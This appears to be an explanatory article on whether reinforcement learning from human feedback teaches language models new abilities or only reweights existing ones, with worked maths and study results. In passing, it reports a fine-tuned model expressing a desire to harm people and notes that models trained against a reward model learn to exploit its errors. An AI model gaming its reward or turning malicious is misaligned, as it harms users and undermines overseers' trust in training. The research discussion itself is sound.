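# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Does It Add Capabilities or Reshape Existing Ones?

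## How a language model is trained and where human feedback enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT made this method standard in 2022. Some researchers think RLHF only brings out abilities the model already has, while others think reinforcement learning can add new ones. Researchers also disagree about whether RLHF is a one-off adjustment before release or a form of continuing learning, and both disputes depend on details of the procedure.

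### Pretraining

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. To generate a passage, the model draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Large models have billions of parameters, and the largest have trillions.

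Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. A typical run covers 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. In Lambert's example, the text is "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, gave the name in a full sentence, added the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. Both models gave the right name. The example is hand-picked, but it shows why many people came to see the later training as a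 matter of style.

### Supervised fine-tuning

All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model trains to predict those answers token by token. The computation is the same as in pretraining, but the dataset is much smaller and more carefully chosen.

InstructGPT is the best example of these stages because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the numbers. The researchers started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out an earlier InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. The contractors wrote prompts for the first version because there were no such customers yet.

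| Stage | Training prompts | Written by contractors | Sent by customers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of the model's outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | The prompt only |

### From comparisons to a score

Human preferences enter at the second stage. Many qualities of an answer are easy to recognise but hard to specify, and ranking several answers often takes less effort than writing an expert one. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine outputs, which yields 6 to 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

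The pairs train a reward model. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. To get from pairs to numbers, OpenAI used the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of one beating the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

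Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the contractor preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The reward model's score is $r_\phi$, with $\phi$ standing for its weights, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training picks the weights that make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

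$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim C}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $C$ is the collection of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. If the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, it gives the contractor's choice a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it has the two the wrong way round by 2 points, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.1. Only gaps count. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt would change nothing, so a reward has no meaning except relative to other answers to the same prompt.

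The signal from human feedback is noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted contractors' choices 72% of the time when they had trained on those contractors' data and 70% of the time when they had not. So a reward model predicts a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor does. OpenAI used a single reward model of 6 billion parameters for every size of InstructGPT, partly because larger ones were unstable in training. In the next stage, the 175-billion-parameter model was therefore trained on scores from a model about a thirtieth its size.

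### Reinforcement learning against the score

In the third stage nobody writes or ranks anything. The language model receives a prompt and generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) nudges the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT went through this loop 256,000 times on about 31,000 distinct prompts, or roughly eight answers per prompt. The training maximises

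$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The language model in training is $\pi$ (reinforcement learning calls it the policy), and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. $D$ is the set of prompts. The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a fixed copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

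$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every output, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

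The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give this reason in *Direct Preference Optimization* and add that, without the penalty, the model's output can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the term "KL budget" for how far the designer lets the model move from its starting point.

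InstructGPT used a $\beta$ of 0.02. If training makes an answer a hundred times more likely than it was under the reference model, the penalty for that answer is about 0.09 points of reward, because the logarithm of 100 is 4.6. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.09 corresponds to a preference of 52 to 48, so a slight preference is enough to offset the penalty for a hundredfold change in probability. The penalty keeps the model near its starting point only on a logarithmic scale, which leaves room for very different behaviour. The objective also has an exact mathematical solution, which is central to the argument that RLHF only selects among existing abilities.

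Reinforcement learning alone made the model worse on several public language benchmarks, so OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining updates into this stage for the final InstructGPT, which reversed most of the decline. Contractors clearly preferred the final model's answers to GPT-3's.

### How much of the training this is

Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Ouyang and colleagues reported that supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, which together is under 2% of the computation used for pretraining. Two years later, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported an even smaller share in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), with post-training taking 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU hours. That figure probably understates the work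 behind post-training, which also transferred reasoning ability from DeepSeek's separate R1 models.

Post-training is no longer as small a part of training as these figures suggest. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's post-training budget for a later model exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost. For the Allen Institute's fully open model, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days for everything up to the base model, 9 days for post-training, and then a further 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs. That last run used about 4,700 GPU-days, compared with roughly 41,000 for the main pretraining run.

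The distinction between pretraining and post-training has also become less clear. Olmo 3's developers added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens before post-training and deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in it. Such a base model has already been trained on the kinds of tasks used in post-training, which complicates any comparison of the model before and after post-training.

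### DPO and RLVR

Two relatives of RLHF come up constantly in the dispute over capabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the human comparisons but drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the language model can stand in for the reward model, if one takes an answer's score to be $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become than under the reference model. Putting that score into the reward model's loss gives

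$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim C}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\rho(y) = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the number of times likelier answer $y$ has become. The model learns straight from a fixed file of pairs and need not generate anything while it trains. "Preference training" covers RLHF and DPO together.

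Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The program might compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run tests on code. The reward therefore doesn't depend on human preferences or on a model's imperfect approximation of them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that in mathematics, weakening or removing the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, can give better results. Because of these differences, findings about RLVR don't automatically apply to RLHF.

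The effects of different kinds of training are hard to separate in a finished model. Olmo 3's reasoning model went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. DeepSeek-V3.2 trained on reasoning, tool use and human preferences in a single reinforcement learning stage. The term "human feedback" is also used more loosely now, since much of the feedback, as Lambert notes, comes from other AI models.

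### After release

After a model is released, its weights normally stay fixed, so everyone using a given version has the same weights, and conversations don't change them. Providers update models centrally, at intervals of weeks to months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) list obstacles to more frequent updates: the training infrastructure required, the risk that new learning overwrites old, and the need to repeat evaluation and safety testing each time. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) ranks the testing problem above the cost of computing. Every benchmark report, security review and external approval applies to one exact set of weights and is no longer valid once those weights change.

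A model with frozen weights can still adapt within a conversation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, called this in-context learning. The model does a task better when the prompt includes examples of it, typically 10 to 100. In the notation above, training changes $\pi$, while in-context learning changes only $x$, so the improvement disappears when the examples are removed from the prompt.

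Stored notes can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can write down what it learned from one job and look it up before the next. *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains that if the weights are fixed, "all adaptation must come from the input". Tablan and colleagues tested such a system on 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks, each attempted four times. With notes written after hearing only whether an attempt had succeeded, Mistral Large, a French open-weight model, reached 1.6 times its ordinary success rate. When it was also shown the correct actions after each failure, it reached 2.6 times. Some of that improvement must be recall, since the tasks were repeated. But the experiment does show that the learning is stored in the notes, because the model's weights never changed. Mistral Large also beat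 its unaided score by 22 percentage points when given notes written by a different model, Claude Sonnet 5.

### What changes, and when

In the reinforcement learning stage, a model learns from answers it has just generated. The literature often calls this online or on-policy training, but "online" causes confusion because all of it can happen inside the developer's data centre before any user sees the model. "Fresh sampling" is a safer name. InstructGPT also had a slower loop, in which customers' prompts to one version became training material for the next. Ouyang and colleagues note that collecting comparisons and retraining "can be iterated continuously", but in practice most of their comparisons came from the supervised models, before reinforcement learning had begun.

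What feedback training changes is a separate question from when the change happens. The training may make a model produce reliably what it could already produce occasionally, or it may give the model a new ability. Either change could happen in a run that ends before release or in a process that continues during use. For example, a single run before release could teach a model an entirely new skill, while a system retrained every night on its users' ratings might only ever change its tone.

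## The case that human feedback only selects among existing abilities

The view that RLHF only brings out existing abilities goes back to the developers of InstructGPT. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike suggested that the process "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting. They reasoned that the training could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining.

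This view fits the announcement's finding that contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model can hardly have contained more knowledge than one over a hundred times its size, so it must have made better use of what it had. OpenAI later found that RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam scores, which also supports this view. The 2% figure is weaker support, because a model could still learn something important from a small share of the computation, and that share has since grown.

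*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this view the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the training that follows, teaches the model which of the many formats it has seen to use when talking to people. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

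*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this idea with code. A base model's training data includes a great deal of both good and bad code. The model can write good code but often doesn't, because good code isn't always the most probable continuation. Training it to write good code then mostly changes how often it does something it could already do.

### The solution of the training objective

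The mathematical argument for this view starts from the objective that RLHF maximises. Take a single prompt. Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives to answer $y$, $q(y)$ the probability after training, and $R(y)$ the reward. The objective is

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

and the probabilities $q(y)$ must add up to 1. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, solve this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the standard device for maximising under a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each $q(y)$ to zero gives

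$$R(y) - \beta\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)} + 1\right] - \lambda = 0$$

Rearranging, $q(y)$ equals $p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$ times a factor that is the same for every answer. That factor has to be whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1, so

$$q^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that $q^*$ maximizes the objective by rewriting it as $J(q) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q = q^*$.

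The ideal result of RLHF is the original model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Two answers with the same reward keep the same relative odds, and an answer with probability zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, one rambling, one adequate and one excellent, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

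| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Multiplier $e^{R/\beta}$ | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling | 0.900 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 44% |
| Adequate | 0.099 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.732 | 36% |
| Excellent | 0.001 | 3 | 403 | 0.403 | 20% |

The excellent answer is now about 200 times as common, but the old model would already have produced it at least once in about 63% of batches of a thousand attempts. Someone who tries each model only a few times would probably conclude that training had taught it something, since the old model rambled nine times in ten and almost never did better than adequate.

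Li and Liu also work out when a rare answer overtakes a common one. Dividing the formula for answer $a$ by the formula for answer $b$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

In the example, the rambling answer starts out 900 times as likely as the excellent one. The logarithm of 900 is 6.8, and the excellent answer needs a reward advantage of half that, 3.4, to become equally likely. It has only 3. With an advantage of 5, it would be about 25 times as likely as the rambling answer. A modest change in reward can therefore produce what looks like a sudden gain in ability, although the formula has only redistributed probability among possible answers.

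### When the best answer is too rare to find

Suppose instead that the excellent answer has a probability of one in a billion, the other two have about 0.9 and 0.1, and the penalty is weaker, with $\beta$ at 0.1. With the same rewards, the multiplier for the excellent answer is now $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. The formula gives that answer 83% of the probability, the adequate one 17%, and the rambling one less than 0.01%.

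No realistic training run would settle on the excellent answer. The algorithm can't reward an answer that the model never generates, and InstructGPT generated only about eight per prompt. Even a thousand answers would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of including the excellent one. The model would instead learn to give the adequate answer more than 99.9% of the time, and training would appear to have converged.

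InstructGPT's KL penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.02, was too weak to keep the model close to its existing behaviour by itself, although the KL penalty is often credited with doing so in RLHF. At the optimum, one extra point of reward would multiply an answer's odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Real runs stop long before that, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. In practice, the model is limited by which answers appear in its samples and how long training goes on.

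That supports the selection view in part, because training by reward depends on the model already producing something worth rewarding. But it also weakens the view, because the limit lies in the search for answers rather than in the objective, so a better search could move it. The samples also change during training. All answers share the same weights, so practice on one prompt can make a good answer to another prompt more likely. The formula leaves this out because it covers one prompt at a time.

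The phrase "already there" is also a problem, because a language model gives every possible string of tokens a probability above zero, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. If any probability above zero counts as an existing ability, no training could add one. Li and Liu avoid this by counting only what a model can practically produce with a finite number of samples. By that standard, the model could already produce the one-in-a-thousand answer but not the one-in-a-billion answer, although the formula applies to both in the same way.

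### Reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the solution has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicts the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. Here the reference model supplies the prior, $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ acts as the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. The smaller $\beta$ is, the stronger the evidence.

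Korbak and colleagues think RLHF is better described as fitting a target distribution than as reinforcement learning. They point out that without the KL penalty, the output would collapse onto the highest-scoring answers even with a perfect reward and an exhaustive search. Researchers have seen milder versions of this collapse in translation, summarisation and story writing, where the output became repetitive and less fluent. Some methods move a model towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning, and they work about as well. Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF succeeds because it fits the target distribution, not because it maximises reward.

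The Bayesian reading also suggests a way to get the same result without training. A filter draws an answer from the reference model, keeps it with probability $e^{(R(y)-R_{\max})/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward available, and otherwise discards it and draws again. The kept answers follow $q^*$ exactly. In the first example, this takes about 200 draws per kept answer. Korbak and colleagues give filtering as the simplest of several methods that imitate a trained model at the moment of use. This is probably the best argument for the selection view, because filtering leaves the model unchanged. It is less convincing in the second example, where each kept answer would take about 830 million draws. A model that gives such an answer on its first attempt can do something that the reference model and its filter could not do in practice.

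Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary. It doesn't explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and the ideal posterior may be a distribution that no network of the given design can represent. The prior is also the model after supervised fine-tuning, not the base model, and Li and Liu point out that the example answers used at that stage can add behaviour the base model rarely or never produced. So even a proof that the reinforcement learning stage only reweights the prior's outputs would not show what the supervised stage had added.

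### Selecting a character

The formula also gives a separate solution for each prompt, so it can't explain why InstructGPT behaved differently even on prompts it had never seen in training. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer an explanation that applies the same Bayesian idea to characters instead of answers.

Proponents of this view start from the premise that text comes from many kinds of people, so a model that predicts it well must learn to imitate them, along with fictional characters and machines. *The Persona Selection Model* treats a base model as having a range of hypotheses about the assistant in a dialogue, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example makes the characters who would have given that answer more probable and the others less probable. Users of the finished product mostly talk to the character that ends up most probable.

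This accounts for some odd results. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people. Others trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it went on to state that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The training data didn't directly teach either behavior. But someone who slips security holes into code is more likely than most to be malicious, and someone who uses the old bird names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the model did not show the broader malice, since writing such code was now just following instructions.

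There are also signs that the base model's behavior persists in the assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming notebook file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem.

All of this concerns character more than skill, and *The Persona Selection Model* doesn't claim that it settles the question of capabilities. The paper allows for new abilities after pretraining. For instance, no character in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so the model has to learn it later. Marks and colleagues write that it is "very poorly understood" how true it is that post-training only elicits existing abilities, and they cite one study on each side. In one, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were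 rare in pretraining data. In the other, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. Marks and colleagues also think that the strictest version of the view, on which fine-tuning only updates a predictive model on evidence, is somewhat too strong, and they expect the case for elicitation to weaken as developers spend more on post-training.

### How much information a ranking carries

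Another argument for the selection view is that people's rankings contain very little information. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a complete ranking of them carries at most 18.5 bits. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on 33,207 prompts. If every ranking had covered nine answers, the total would be at most about 614,000 bits, or 77 kilobytes. With four answers per ranking, it would be at most 19 kilobytes. The rankings actually carried less information than these maximums, because some orders are much more predictable than others and contractors often disagreed. By comparison, the weights of the largest GPT-3 take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

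Pretraining supplies far more information than human feedback. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, roughly estimates that GPT-4 has about 3 bits of storage in its weights for every token of training text. At that rate, all of InstructGPT's rankings are equivalent to about 200,000 tokens, or roughly one long novel. That seems like enough data to teach a model which of its existing habits people like, but too little to teach it medicine or programming.

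This argument would also wrongly rule out learning Go. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so perfect play adds no information to them in the information-theoretic sense. Yet nobody becomes a strong player by reading the rules. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, used no human games, and reached superhuman strength through computation, by playing millions of games against itself. The number of bits in human feedback limits how much a model can learn about what people want, but not how good the model can become at providing it if it can practise against a reliable score.

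Later results have made the number of bits in the training signal look like a worse guide to ability. In the standard comparison, pretraining gets a signal from every token, while reinforcement learning gets perhaps one bit from a whole answer. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes accepting that reasoning and then finding the continuing successes of reinforcement learning on language models "pretty mysterious". If reinforcement learning were as weak as the bit count implies, it shouldn't have worked nearly so well.

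Still, RLHF lacks some of the advantages of training on Go. The rules of Go score a finished game correctly no matter how strong the players become. A reward model can score answers wrongly, and a model that practises against it for long enough learns to exploit its errors. InstructGPT also had very little practice. The information argument doesn't prove that reward can't teach new skills, but for these reasons its conclusion may well be right about RLHF as OpenAI did it in 2022.

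### A thousand examples

The main experimental support for the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from LIMA itself. Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with good answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. They collected 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They made the prompts as varied as possible but kept all the answers in the style of a helpful assistant. They used no reinforcement learning and no comparisons.

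They then gave 300 new prompts to LIMA and five other models and had crowd workers compare the answers. The workers rated LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also beat the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, rating half of them excellent and failing six.

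Two smaller experiments provide stronger evidence. In the first, training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many examples didn't improve its answers, as graded by ChatGPT, but more varied prompts and better-written answers in the training data did. In the second, the researchers tested LIMA in conversations of several turns, which its training data didn't contain, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns. After they added 30 sample dialogues to the training set, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are surely too few to teach a model how conversation works, so it must have had that ability already.

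LIMA's headline comparisons give this view only limited support. GPT-4 beat LIMA outright in 57% of cases. LIMA's win over DaVinci003 isn't a clean test of RLHF, because the two models differed in pretraining as well as in later training. A clean test would apply LIMA's fine-tuning and RLHF to separate copies of the same base model. Zhou and colleagues also found LIMA less robust than commercial products, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often produced a weak answer.

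### Three examples and no training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared models that shared a base, without changing any weights. To measure how much post-training changes a model, they first had Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model trained with RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts. At each token, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and they clustered near the start of the answer. Names, numbers and other facts mostly matched.

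This is good evidence that the two models contain the same knowledge, but the method favours the base model by giving it a correct beginning, written by the chat model, at every step. In an answer of 250 tokens, about 20 would still fall outside the base model's top three predictions. Any of these might be the one that leads to a correct answer, and a single wrong digit is enough to spoil a calculation.

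Their second experiment meets this objection, because the base model has to write the whole answer. Lin and colleagues put a fixed text of 1,011 tokens in front of each prompt. It contained general instructions and three sample questions with carefully styled answers. They called the method URIAL. GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary prompts, and ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 prompts that tested safety. These are the average scores out of 5:

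| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Version with post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (supervised only) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

With the larger Llama, a prompt of a page and a half did slightly better than Meta's whole post-training process. In one case, post-training even made an answer worse. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the base Mistral model with URIAL correctly gave the new name, while the fine-tuned version denied that the name had changed. OpenAI had described GPT-3's hidden abilities as difficult to bring out by prompting, but on these questions a well-designed prompt brought out most such abilities in these models.

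With three ordinary examples in place of the styled ones, Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18. Switching to the styled examples and adding the instructions raised the average by more than a point without changing the model's weights or knowledge. Even the score for factual accuracy rose from 3.56 to 4.16, probably both because the styled examples drew out more accurate answers and because the graders found well-presented answers more believable. Lambert objects to the phrase "just style transfer", arguing that style is central to what RLHF is good for and that it improves capability too.

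Lin and colleagues also modelled their examples on the structured, polite manner of ChatGPT and GPT-4, a manner that human feedback had helped to produce. URIAL therefore shows that a prompt can imitate the result of RLHF once somebody knows what that result looks like. Lin and colleagues expect that models will still need tuning for mathematics, programming and tasks that involve acting in an environment.

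### Mathematics keeps improving

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) criticized LIMA and URIAL for relying on open-ended questions and graders' preferences. They instead used tests with right answers, covering school mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000 where a dataset was large enough. Accuracy kept rising, roughly as a power of the number of examples, with no sign of the plateau that Zhou and colleagues had found.

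They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. On the mathematics test, the LIMA-trained model got 14.7% of the problems right and the mathematics-trained model got 46.5%. On the multi-step questions, the scores were 21% and 36%. They then had GPT-4o judge which model gave better answers to the mathematics problems, using the instructions from the LIMA study. GPT-4o chose the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the more accurate model 0.24% of the time. This is a serious problem for evidence that rests on preferences alone, as much of the evidence for the hypothesis does.

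After 100 examples, the models had mostly stopped making formatting mistakes, as the hypothesis predicts, but their reasoning mistakes kept declining as the number of examples grew. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

Their results refute the claim that a handful of examples is enough for every task, but they are less decisive about whether the extra examples taught the model anything new. A model that gets 46.5% of problems right may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may now solve on the first attempt problems it would previously have solved once in fifty attempts. Accuracy rises either way, and the study didn't measure how many problems the base model could solve with repeated sampling. It also covered only supervised fine-tuning and left RLHF for later work.

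One part of the study avoids that ambiguity. The researchers wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when the pretraining data for Llama 3 8B ended. The base model answered 8 of the 100 direct questions correctly. It answered 65 after fine-tuning on the events, and 81 if it had first been trained on multi-step reasoning. More sampling would not have reliably produced facts that weren't in the model's training data, so post-training can add knowledge. But it did so here because someone had written the facts into the training answers. A person who ranks a model's outputs supplies no such text and can only reward a fact after the model produces it.

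## The case that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities

Feedback can't supply a fact that a model never produces, but a learner can approach a skill gradually. A simulated robot that can't do a backflip can still tip backwards a little further than last time, and a person watching can reward that. Many small improvements could add up to an ability that the learner didn't have at the start.

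### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The clearest example predates the use of RLHF on large language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks from random weights, with no pretraining, to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A person watched pairs of clips, each lasting one or two seconds, and chose the better one. These choices trained a reward model, and the network learned to earn higher scores from that model. Both trained at the same time, so people kept judging the network's latest behaviour.

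| Behaviour | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Flipped, landed upright and repeated |
| Two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time |
| Eight standard robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
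| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Improved substantially on most, but never passed the first level of Qbert |

A network with random weights has almost no chance of producing a run of backflips, so this training created a new ability on any reasonable definition. InstructGPT used the same basic recipe five years later. The algorithm itself therefore doesn't confine a model to what it can already do. If RLHF on language models is limited in this way, the cause must be something else, such as the reward model or the amount of practice.

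The backflip also weakens the argument that human feedback carries too little information to teach a skill. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the network learned the backflip from 900 bits of feedback, and people judged less than 1% of its practice.

Still, robots are easier to teach this way than language models. A small change in a robot's movement usually makes a small visible difference, so people can compare even random movements. A proof with one wrong step, however, can look as good as a correct one. The reward model also needs new comparisons as the learner's behavior changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a network playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

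### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned pretrained GPT-3-style models on the posters' own summaries, then trained them against a reward model. Their dataset contained 64,832 human comparisons.

People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on feedback also wrote longer summaries, which explained some of their advantage, but a 6.7-billion-parameter version was still preferred to the posters' summaries about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length. On news articles, it nearly matched a model of the same size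 trained on news summaries, although it had been trained only on Reddit.

So human feedback can take a language model past the quality of the examples it learned from, but that doesn't mean the model is writing anything it couldn't have written before. A model that imitates thousands of Reddit users will sometimes write like the best of them, and training could just make it do so more often. In a side experiment, Stiennon and colleagues drew several summaries from a model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This improved quality more than choosing by ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a human summary. Evidently, sampling more was enough to get some of the better summaries. The researchers also couldn't afford to spend as much on high-quality written examples as they had on comparisons, so they don't know whether better examples would have worked equally well.

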